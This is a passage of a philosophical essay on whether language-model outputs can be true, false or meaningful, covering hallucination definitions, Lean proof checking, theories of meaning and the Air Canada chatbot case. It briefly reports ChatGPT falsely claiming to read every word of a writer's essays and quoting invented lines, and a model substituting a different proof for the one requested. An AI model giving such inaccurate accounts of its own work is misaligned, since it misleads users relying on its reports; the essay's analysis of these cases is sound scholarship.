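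Van Deemter (2024) points out in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that a body of text as large as the training text tends to contradict itself. This is a difficulty for the view that the training text is part of the context and so can support a likely continuation even when the prompt doesn't. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if some pages date the landing to 1968 and others to 1969, the training text supports every possible output, including July 1970. One could switch to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but it would then be considerably harder to say what "follows from the training text" means.

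### Faithfulness, factuality and entailment

Researchers who evaluate computer-generated text call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. A survey by Ji and colleagues, which van Deemter discusses, divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In a summary of the leaflet, "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969" is therefore an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true, while "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968" is false but isn't a hallucination. Adding that Armstrong came from Ohio, which is true but which the leaflet doesn't mention, would be an extrinsic hallucination.

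OpenAI defines a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true, which reverses the verdicts on the two dates. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about nearly every hallucination they count in the same set of summaries.

van Deemter tries to make the comparison with the source more exact. He starts with simple systems that turn data into sentences, and in his example the data describe a restaurant, x, as Italian and low in price. He asks whether the output follows from the data, and whether the data follow from the output. Logicians write the first relation as "input ⊨ output", which means that the input can't be true while the output is false.

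| Output | Does it follow from the data? | Do the data follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant | yes | yes | well matched |
| x is an Italian restaurant | yes | no | too weak |
| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | no | yes | too strong |
| x is a veggie restaurant | no | no | independent |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | no | no | contradicts the data |

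Earlier schemes grouped some of these outputs together. Ji and colleagues treat the third and fourth alike, as extrinsic hallucinations. Dušek and Kasner treat the fourth and fifth alike, because each adds something and leaves something out. But a vegetarian who books a table because of the third output runs a different risk from someone who turns up expecting Norwegian food. Van Deemter also separates tautologies, such as "x is Italian or not", from the other outputs. Tautologies follow from any data, so a system could achieve perfect validity in context by producing nothing else.

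He acknowledges that the scheme ignores truth in the real world and applies in full only when the task is to express all the information in the input. A summary should follow from the document, but the document shouldn't follow from the summary, because a summary leaves things out. When someone asks a chatbot a question, there is no input to express, so the evaluator has to check whether the answer is objectively true. The novelist's request doesn't fit the scheme either, because she wanted an output that is "too strong" for the first ten chapters.

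Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé propose a more general definition in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They imagine a person in a situation *h*, which covers what she already knows and what she wants to find out. She can consult content that people wrote, or she can prompt a model. The model succeeds if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of propositions that a reader takes from the model's output, and the right side is the set that an idealised person could draw from reliable human content. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In their example, Alice asks for the primary inputs of photosynthesis, and the right-hand set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. The output "light and CO₂" succeeds, though incomplete. "Light, CO₂ and soil" fails because soil isn't in the right-hand set, and they call this a hallucination.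 A refusal to answer always succeeds, since the empty set is a subset of every set. They consider this a strength of the definition because it gives a model credit for humility, but it also means that a chatbot could succeed every time by refusing every question.

They call this kind of success both "soundness" and "entailment", but neither word quite fits. Their soundness is closer to validity in context, because the human content may itself contain untruths. They acknowledge that a proposition can be "non-hallucinatory yet still not true". If the leaflet is the content that Alice would consult, "July 1968" succeeds. The formula also differs from entailment when read literally. "Photosynthesis has at least two primary inputs" follows from the right-hand set in the example but isn't one of its three members, so it counts as a hallucination. Adding everything that follows from the set's members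 would fix this and bring the definition closer to van Deemter's.

The definition also counts some true outputs as failures. A user asked the support chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, how to write some Python code, and it answered correctly. The content it was supposed to rely on covered only customer service, so the answer lacked support and the definition counts it as a failure, just like an invented fact. Klarna may reasonably not want its support chatbot to teach programming, but few people would call correct advice about Python a hallucination, and "off-topic" describes the problem better.

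Floridi, Jia and Tohmé keep truth separate from success. They pick out one possible world as the actual one and count a proposition as true if it holds there. They offer success, in their sense, as an addition to truth rather than a replacement for it.

### What a proof checker checks

A proof seems to offer the best chance of being both true and valid in context. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs, and its checker tests every step of a proof against fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in use, barring a fault in the checker. An author can mark an unfinished step with the keyword "sorry", so a complete proof mustn't contain one. An author can also add new axioms, and if one of them is false, Lean will accept whatever follows from it, just as a faithful summary repeats any wrong dates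 in the leaflet.

So Lean checks validity in context very strictly, where the context is a set of definitions and axioms. Mathematicians have few doubts about the standard axioms, and that is why they normally treat a proof Lean accepts as establishing its theorem. (Whether the world contains numbers for a theorem to be true of is an old dispute, but mathematicians find errors in proofs without settling it.)

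Lean checks only the formal theorem, so it can't detect whether that theorem means the same thing as the English one. For example, Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. This is correct for the operation that Lean's library defines, but "two minus three is zero" is false as most people would understand it. If a model translates an English theorem about subtraction carelessly, Lean may accept a proof of something other than what the author meant.

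On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

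OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

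A sign error in a proof removes the support for its theorem, but the theorem may still be true, just as "July 1969" in a summary of the leaflet is true without the leaflet's support. The two manuscripts that depend on the broken construction are more like the output that repeats July 1968, because they would be unsound even if their reasoning were faultless.

There is a further gap, between the English proof and the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, warn that when a model translates an English proof into Lean and Lean accepts the result, this doesn't show that the English proof was correct. Their simplest example is the theorem that

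p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the supposed factorisation gives −1, whereas p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead produced a Lean proof with the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which really is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is good, but the English proof is as bad as before.

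They found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI had announced in September, before the October manuscripts. The proof is meant to show that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, break down in a finite time. One lemma in the English paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a certain function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5 derivatives to reach the same conclusion. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in this lemma, its output described the same mismatch. Citing that output would make little sense if a model's output couldn't be true.

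Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's English proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters most to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean code, provided the formal theorem has the right meaning.

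Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case, so if they are right, no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully either. But a person can still compare one lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

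### Why the distinction is not a compromise

This distinction might settle the dispute about truth. Critics of truth talk could call a model's outputs valid or invalid in their context, their opponents could reserve truth for claims about the world, and neither side would have to call the outputs themselves true or false.

This doesn't work, because soundness requires true premises, and the premises are words in the context, many of which may have come from the model. Suppose an assistant produces "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968" and then "So Lyndon Johnson was president at the time". The first sentence is an output when the model produces it and a premise afterwards. The reasoning is unsound because that premise is false. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, when Richard Nixon was president. If the first sentence couldn't be true or false, we couldn't say what had gone wrong.

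Even if the critic gives up soundness and keeps only validity, the usual definition of validity still involves truth. A summary follows from a document when the document can't be true while the summary is false, so the summary has to be the sort of thing that could be false. The same goes for the "⊨" in van Deemter's scheme.

Lean suggests a better reply. It checks whether each step obeys the rules, without checking facts about the Moon or even interpreting the symbols. If validity just means obeying such rules, an output could be valid without being true or false, much as a chess move can be legal. Logicians define a legitimate notion of this kind for formal languages, but English has no complete set of such rules. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather report that promises "wall-to-wall sunshine". Checked word by word against data for a sunny day, the report seems to mention walls that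 aren't in the data, and one has to know what the phrase means to see that it is accurate. Even in Lean, the rules matter because they don't lead from truths to falsehoods.

The critic can still call an output a likely continuation of its context, since this requires neither truth nor meaning. But if likelihood is her only standard, she can't call the summary faithful to the leaflet, because a likely continuation may say things the leaflet doesn't support.

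The distinction is more useful for defending the weak thesis, that outputs can be false but models don't make mistakes. When an assistant repeats the leaflet's date in a summary, the output is false, but it is fair to say that the museum made the mistake and the model passed it on. This defence doesn't work for "July 1970", which appears nowhere in the leaflet.

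## "A bat is stuck in the window": do a model's sentences express anything?

One can check a summary against a leaflet or the world only if the summary means something. A defender of the strong thesis can deny that it does, and so deny that it expresses a proposition that could be true or false.

### An ant, a wave and an octopus

Hilary Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to trace a line resembling a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it doesn't intend to depict anyone. Putnam thought that most people, after a little reflection, would deny that it had drawn Churchill. If they are right, a line that happened to spell "Winston Churchill" wouldn't be his name just because it had the right letters.

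Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, two literary critics, used a poem to make a similar point in "Against Theory" (1982). Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. She can read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. She has to decide whether something wrote the lines (a living sea, perhaps, or Wordsworth's ghost) or whether they are an accident of erosion. Knapp and Michaels held that if the lines are an accident, they only resemble words.

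Not everyone agrees about accidental text. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, quotes the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who imagines picking up a note and using it to ask people for a quarter. If the writing turned out to be spilt ink, Cappelen thinks it would be preposterous to conclude that he had never asked anyone for money.

A model's output depends on how people use words, so it isn't a coincidence like the ant's track, which would have been the same whatever people said. If English speakers had always called the capital of Spain something else, the training text would have been different, and a model would very probably produce that name instead.

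Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined a creature that does learn from human text. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the line and replies in place of one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk but can't keep up when the conversation turns to a coconut catapult, as the blogger anotherpanacea recounts in *Denotation Without Answerability*, and it can't help when a bear attacks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the words and their arrangement) can't learn what the words mean. They define meaning in terms of communicative intention, a speaker's intention to convey particular content to an audience.

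The bear example is poor evidence about present-day models, because their training text contains a great deal about bears and the messages on the octopus's cable didn't. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that a model can learn how concepts relate, such as "big" to "small". anotherpanacea writes that such a system could at least recommend a smaller coconut. Bender and Koller's argument also doesn't establish the strong thesis, because it concerns what a system can learn, and a sentence might have a meaning that its producer never learned, as when someone reads aloud a sentence in a language she doesn't speak.

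### Why intentions seem necessary

Hattiangadi and Schoubye close this gap by arguing about the sentences themselves. Their argument has two premises:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those attitudes.
3. So the sentences that language models produce have no literal meaning.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

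Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has one noun "bat" for a flying mammal and another for a piece of sports equipment, so her sentence can express either of two propositions. In the most telling version, Sita thinks she sees the animal, but the sports equipment is what is stuck there. Everyone else can see this and naturally takes her to be talking about the equipment. They expect most people to say that her sentence was false. If that is right, her intention determined what she said, even though her audience had good reason to understand her differently.

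Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if they know that Sita has poor eyesight and can see distant things only with her red glasses on, they will easily read the second sentence as about Sita. It could also mean that one woman was wearing the other's glasses. When a person produces these sentences, her intention determines which reading is correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about which reading is correct when a model produces them without any such intention.

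Their next example is "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. The sentence is true if it compares him with other boys of five and false if it compares him with people in general, and they hold that the speaker's intention settles which. They allow one exception in passing, for a model's sentence that is "piggy-backing" on what the user wrote. This exception may be large, because assistants mostly write in reply to someone, and a user who asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old has already supplied the comparison.

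### From "bat" to every word

So far the argument covers only sentences with more than one ordinary reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend it to all expressions in four steps. First, expressions are in themselves only sounds, marks or gestures, which people could interpret in endlessly many ways. Second, their interpretation in a public language depends on conventions, which are arbitrary and change over time. Third, a language is useful for communication only if its speakers converge on an interpretation. Fourth, a speaker's communicative intention is needed to determine which conventions apply to her words on a particular occasion.

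The example for the last step is "There is something in the boot". In British English, "boot" can mean the luggage space of a car, whereas in Canadian English it means footwear. They argue that Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But in Toronto she can't use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to expect her Canadian audience to understand.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the attitudes can be implicit. This is their reply to the objection that people don't think about conventions every time they speak, and that small children speak well without having the concept of a convention. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that connection is her implicit intention to talk about the animal, even if she can't describe that intention.

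The fourth step is the doubtful one. Conventions plausibly exist only because members of a community have certain beliefs and intentions, but it doesn't follow that whoever or whatever produces a particular sentence must have them too. The "boot" example shows that something has to determine whether the word is British or Canadian English, and in a conversation between people the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves allow that the audience in Toronto can rule out a meaning the speaker might have intended. They can fairly reply that intention is necessary but not sufficient, though the example alone doesn't establish that.

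### Whether models have the intentions

The second premise rests on how models work. Software splits text into tokens based on how often letter sequences occur, so a token needn't be a meaningful unit. It then turns each token into a number, and the letters of "bat" get the same encoding whether the text is about cricket or caves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that networks of the same general design can process images, brain scans or proteins. They infer that a model cannot encode the fact that its numbers stand for words.

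This describes the input to the network better than what happens inside it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that early systems represented each word by one fixed list of numbers, but current models compute a new representation for every occurrence, depending on the surrounding words. Training moves the representations of some occurrences of "racket" towards words such as "tennis" and "serve", and others towards "din" and "banging". The studies they cite examined BERT, a model that fills in missing words and isn't a chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence about current assistants. But they undermine the claim that a model must treat both kinds of bat alike. People don't hear speech already divided into words either. The same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or, from a pool player, "I want to rack it".

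Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare two ways of answering "How can I get from Jackson Heights to NYU?" Sita understands the names, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the station is near the university, and says so because she wants to help. A model has no memories of Jackson Heights, only of sequences of tokens. Sita may word her answer in several ways that all express the same belief, whereas a model's random sampling may produce inconsistent answers on different runs.

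The comparison is uneven, because it describes Sita in terms of her beliefs and the model in terms of its arithmetic. As anotherpanacea observes, an account of the neurons firing in Sita's brain wouldn't mention any beliefs about the F train either. The appeal to randomness is also weak, since an operator can set the temperature to zero. Still, many people who are confident that models produce meaningful text would hesitate to say they have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić themselves see good reasons to doubt that models have any. Training rewards whole outputs that human raters tend to prefer, and this need not consistently favour texts that convey any one proposition.

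### Names that outlive their users' knowledge

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) respond to the idea that a model is too isolated from the world to talk about it. They begin with Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which said that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". This is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's text is still about Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

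On this account, Luke is connected with Peano because he got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Putnam supported it with a story about Twin Earth, where the liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Similarly, if someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, because "beech" still refers to beeches when she uses it.

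A model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind. The objection that a model has access only to form therefore doesn't show that its words fail to refer, because Luke's sentence refers to Peano whether or not he knows the history that gives the name its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community that uses "Peano" for Peano. They think its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

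Putnam, whose work they draw on, was more sceptical about machines. In the chapter with the ant, he imagined a machine that converses well about apples but has no sense organs. He denied that it refers to apples, since it would go on talking the same way if all the apples vanished. A model without a search tool is in a similar position, because its output about Spain wouldn't change if the government left Madrid tomorrow. But a sailor who has had no news for a month would also write the same letter after the move, and the letter could still be about Madrid.

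Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it makes intentions unnecessary. Saul Kripke, one of its founders, wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to call her pet aardvark that, she isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some slight, implicit intention to follow the community's usage may be necessary, and leave open whether a model could have one. They ask only that nobody hold models to a higher standard than children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even this slight intention and that, in cases like "bat", a general intention to follow the community's usage wouldn't be specific enough anyway.

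Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and transmits his messages. If Izzy learns to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would probably say he has referred to Peano. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires sensory contact, but a weaker reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he has intentions.

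Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare a model with a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a photograph of the ant's track would mean no more than the track. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. If texts in English* had the same statistical properties as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They argue that the model therefore isn't sensitive to meaning.

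This may be a problem for Lederman and Mahowald, who claim that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible, but it isn't one for externalists, who can treat English* as another Twin Earth. Two speakers can be exactly alike inside and mean different things by "water". Likewise, two models with identical weights could produce the same string with different meanings because the strings in their training texts had different histories.

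### Cappelen and Dever's agent

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the boldest case in this debate that AI outputs have meaning. In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they proposed that a system can refer, without intending to, to the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of information under that name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. That result would be absurd, but it counts more against a rule that gives a name the same referent on every occasion than against externalism in general.

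Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what users observe, for example that it understands a question about the capital of France, and argue that it has the beliefs, desires and other states that would make sense of such observations. They therefore reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise as well as their first. They also call it a fallacy to infer from a model's failures that it has no mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

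Much depends on how reliable the observations are. People also attributed understanding to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' own words back into questions. Stone and Stojnić also object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what communicative intentions would be if ChatGPT had them. A reader who finds the second premise plausible will want to defend the claim that a model's sentences have meaning without rejecting that premise.

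### Stone and Stojnić: words without intentions

Stone and Stojnić offer such a defence. They set out three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful sentences; a sentence is meaningful only if there are communicative intentions behind it; and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false even of people.

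Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet her sentence is false, not meaningless. This is a difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that an implicit intention consists in a thought leading to speech. Her sentence came from a thought about cats, so on their account the intention behind it was to say something true about cats. They can deny that this made "rats" mean cats, since intentions must respect conventions, but they still have to explain how the sentence came to be about rats.

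On Stone and Stojnić's account, a person produces a particular word when the process that generates her speech selects it from her mental lexicon, the store of words in her head. In the quiz, the process selected "rats" by mistake. Two utterances are of the same word if the items selected in producing them trace back, from speaker to speaker, to the same coinage. "Racket" for a noise and "racket" for tennis are two words because they have different origins. The emperor's name "Napoleon" and the aardvark's name "Napoleon" are also two words, so "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both. If a wave leaves marks in the sand that spell "Spain", they aren't a word, because nothing selected them from a lexicon.

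A model passes this test if it has learned something like a lexicon in training and its output depends on selecting from that lexicon. Stone and Stojnić think that representations of words such as "racket" are evidence that models do this. Once a system has produced an English word, the word has its conventional meaning even if the system is not itself following the conventions, just as people can recognise a chess program's moves as chess moves although the program has no intention of following the rules.

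This account also gives another explanation of Sita's mistake. When she took the sports equipment for an animal, her thought activated the word for the animal, and she produced that word. Her sentence was therefore false. One can accept that it was false without accepting that an intention fixed its meaning, so the example supports the first premise less strongly than it seemed to.

In other cases people go by the public meaning of an utterance rather than the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants a patient, Mary, to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours". But the watch has stopped, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse who gives Jane the medication at the wrong time can rightly say that she followed his instructions. If he instead accidentally sends the nurse a text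 meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", she is not mistaken in thinking that it means something.

Pronouns are harder. Stone and Stojnić hold that grammatical rules, not speakers' intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the second clause describes a result of the first, and to Stanley if the two clauses describe parallel events. They argue that people follow such rules because they hear a mistake in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". The parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though listeners can easily see that the speaker must have meant Thatcher. But the rules determine who "him" is only once it is settled whether Liz's poke was a result or a parallel event, and Stone and Stojnić call the first sentence ambiguous between the two.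 If a model produces that sentence with no surrounding text, their rules may allow both readings.

Stone and Stojnić readily admit that their account sets a low bar for meaning. They count even the output of an imagined bot that mindlessly retrieves passages and stitches together paraphrases of them as meaningful English. They want an account of meaning that lets people criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word". It then quoted lines she had never written. The obvious criticism is that the reply was false. Someone who thinks it meaningless has to say instead that ChatGPT produced a string which readers are liable to interpret as a false claim. That is consistent but cumbersome, and Stone and Stojnić fear that the same caution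 would reduce the meaning of human speech to whatever listeners take it to mean.

### Meaning as make-believe

Defenders of the strong thesis have to explain why meaningless text is so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give it "ersatz" meaning by pretending, in effect, that a competent speaker of English produced it. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But the reader will naturally take it to mean the animal, because the other reading is irrelevant to her question and obviously false, so she ends up with a true belief about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this kind of interpretation themselves when they credit ChatGPT as their source for the average height of a five-year-old boy.

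Mallory develops the idea of pretence. He reviews three reasons for thinking that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless: the outputs lack the right causal connections to the world, they come without communicative intentions, and the systems that produce them don't follow conventions. But he also wants to explain how someone can learn from Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. He answers that chatbots are fictional characters and that their users are playing a game of make-believe.

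He takes the theory from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In a game where the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, and facts about the carpet determine what the players are supposed to imagine. A prop doesn't have to be made for the purpose. Walton thought that people could read and enjoy a story about three bears if cracks in a rock happened to spell it out. Props can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where Crotone is. When Siri outputs "Ouagadougou", the user is supposed to imagine that someone has answered her question, and she can believe the answer outside the game because the system is reliable.

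Mallory applies this to the best-known story about ELIZA. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that the program could induce delusions. Mallory finds it more likely that she was absorbed in a fiction, like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the program was a new form of intelligent life, she might have worried about turning it off at night.

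This account is kinder to the secretary, and it may well be right about ELIZA. But Mallory's argument for his general conclusion is that make-believe is a better explanation than mass delusion, and it assumes that the outputs are meaningless. If Stone and Stojnić are right, a simpler explanation is that people read English sentences and understand them. Mallory's theory also has to cover calculators. He accepts that a calculator produces mere marks, which users treat as numerals within a game, but few people who add up a bill will recognise this as what they are doing. And someone who takes a chatbot's article for a journalist's isn't pretending. Mallory grants that such people are simply mistaken, but they may still learn the capital of Spain from the article.

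### "Madrid is the capital of Spain"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The views differ as follows.

| View | Is the sentence true, false or neither? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | left open | The octopus argument concerns what a system can learn. |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | neither | It expresses no proposition, though a reader can get a true belief from it. |
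| Mandelkern and Linzen | true, if the model belongs to the linguistic community | "Madrid" and "Spain" then refer through their histories. |
| Cappelen and Dever | true | ChatGPT uses the words meaningfully, as a person would. |
| Stone and Stojnić | true | The words have their conventional meanings, whatever the system intends. |
| Mallory | literally neither | In the game someone has said that Madrid is the capital, and the user can carry this out of the game. |

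In 2021, Bender and other colleagues took a stronger position, calling the meaning that readers find in such text an illusion. On that view, the sentence is neither true nor false. Lederman and Mahowald side with those who call the sentence true, because they think it gets its meaning from what people wrote.

Nobody thinks the sentence false. If the chatbot had produced "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", every "true" in the table would become "false" and every "neither" would stay as it is. So even the defenders of the strong thesis don't disagree with anyone about Spain, or about which answer a user should believe. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this one fits the description. (Whether the chatbot has asserted anything is a separate question. Stone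 and Stojnić call the sentence true while leaving open whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, means anything by it.)

### No meaning, or several

A sentence can be ambiguous without being meaningless. Suppose a model writes "She was wearing her red glasses" in a passage about two women, and nothing determines how to read it. The sentence still has four possible readings, because either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. Whether it matters which reading is correct depends on what happened.

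| Reading | If Maya wore her own red glasses and Sita wore none | If nobody wore glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wore Maya's red glasses | true | false |
| Maya wore Sita's red glasses | false | false |
| Sita wore Sita's red glasses | false | false |
| Sita wore Maya's red glasses | false | false |

If nobody wore glasses, the sentence is false on every reading, and refusing to call it false seems perverse. If Maya wore her own, it is true on one reading and false on three, so its truth can fairly be called indeterminate. Philosophers have long treated vague words this way. According to supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Williamson's contradiction doesn't arise here, because each of the four propositions is either true or false, and it is only unsettled which of them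 the sentence expresses.

"A bat is stuck in the window" works in the same way. If the window is empty, the sentence is false whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. If there is an animal in the window and no sports equipment, its truth is indeterminate unless something selects the animal reading. In an actual exchange something usually would, such as a question about getting wildlife out of a house. A few outputs do remain indeterminate. If the prompt favours neither reading, there may be no fact about which "bat" the model selected, even on Stone and Stojnić's account.

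Hattiangadi and Schoubye will reply that this limits the readings to four, or two, without saying what limits them. Iowa and New Mexico also have towns called Madrid, and the sentence about the capital of Spain is false if "Madrid" names either of them. If every use of the name is an acceptable reading, even that sentence is indeterminate. If we also allow every possible language in which those marks could mean something, no output will be true on all its readings. They are right that something has to exclude the reading on which "Madrid" names the town in Iowa.

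But the conversation and the way people use the word could settle which Madrid is meant, without any intention in the model. The user asked about Spain, in English, and most of the text in which "Madrid" occurs near "capital" and "Spain" is about the Spanish city. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference considerably less determinate. They add that this is also true of people, on a smaller scale. A person who has lived in both Toronto and London may say "boot" when even she isn't sure which variety of English she is speaking. Her sentence would then be indeterminate, but that is no reason to think all her other sentences are meaningless.

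Suppose a driver in Leeds asks an assistant where to find the spare wheel, and it outputs "It's in the boot". Her question, the topic and the place all favour British English, so she opens the back of the car, where she can see whether the sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that she has only pretended that the sentence means something. They can show this only if nothing but the producer's intention could have selected British English, and their example of Sita and the boot doesn't rule out other factors.

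## The Air Canada chatbot: can a statement be false if nobody asserts it?

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled and wanted the reduced rate should submit their tickets within 90 days of issue, using a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, which stated that the airline didn't accept claims after the trip.

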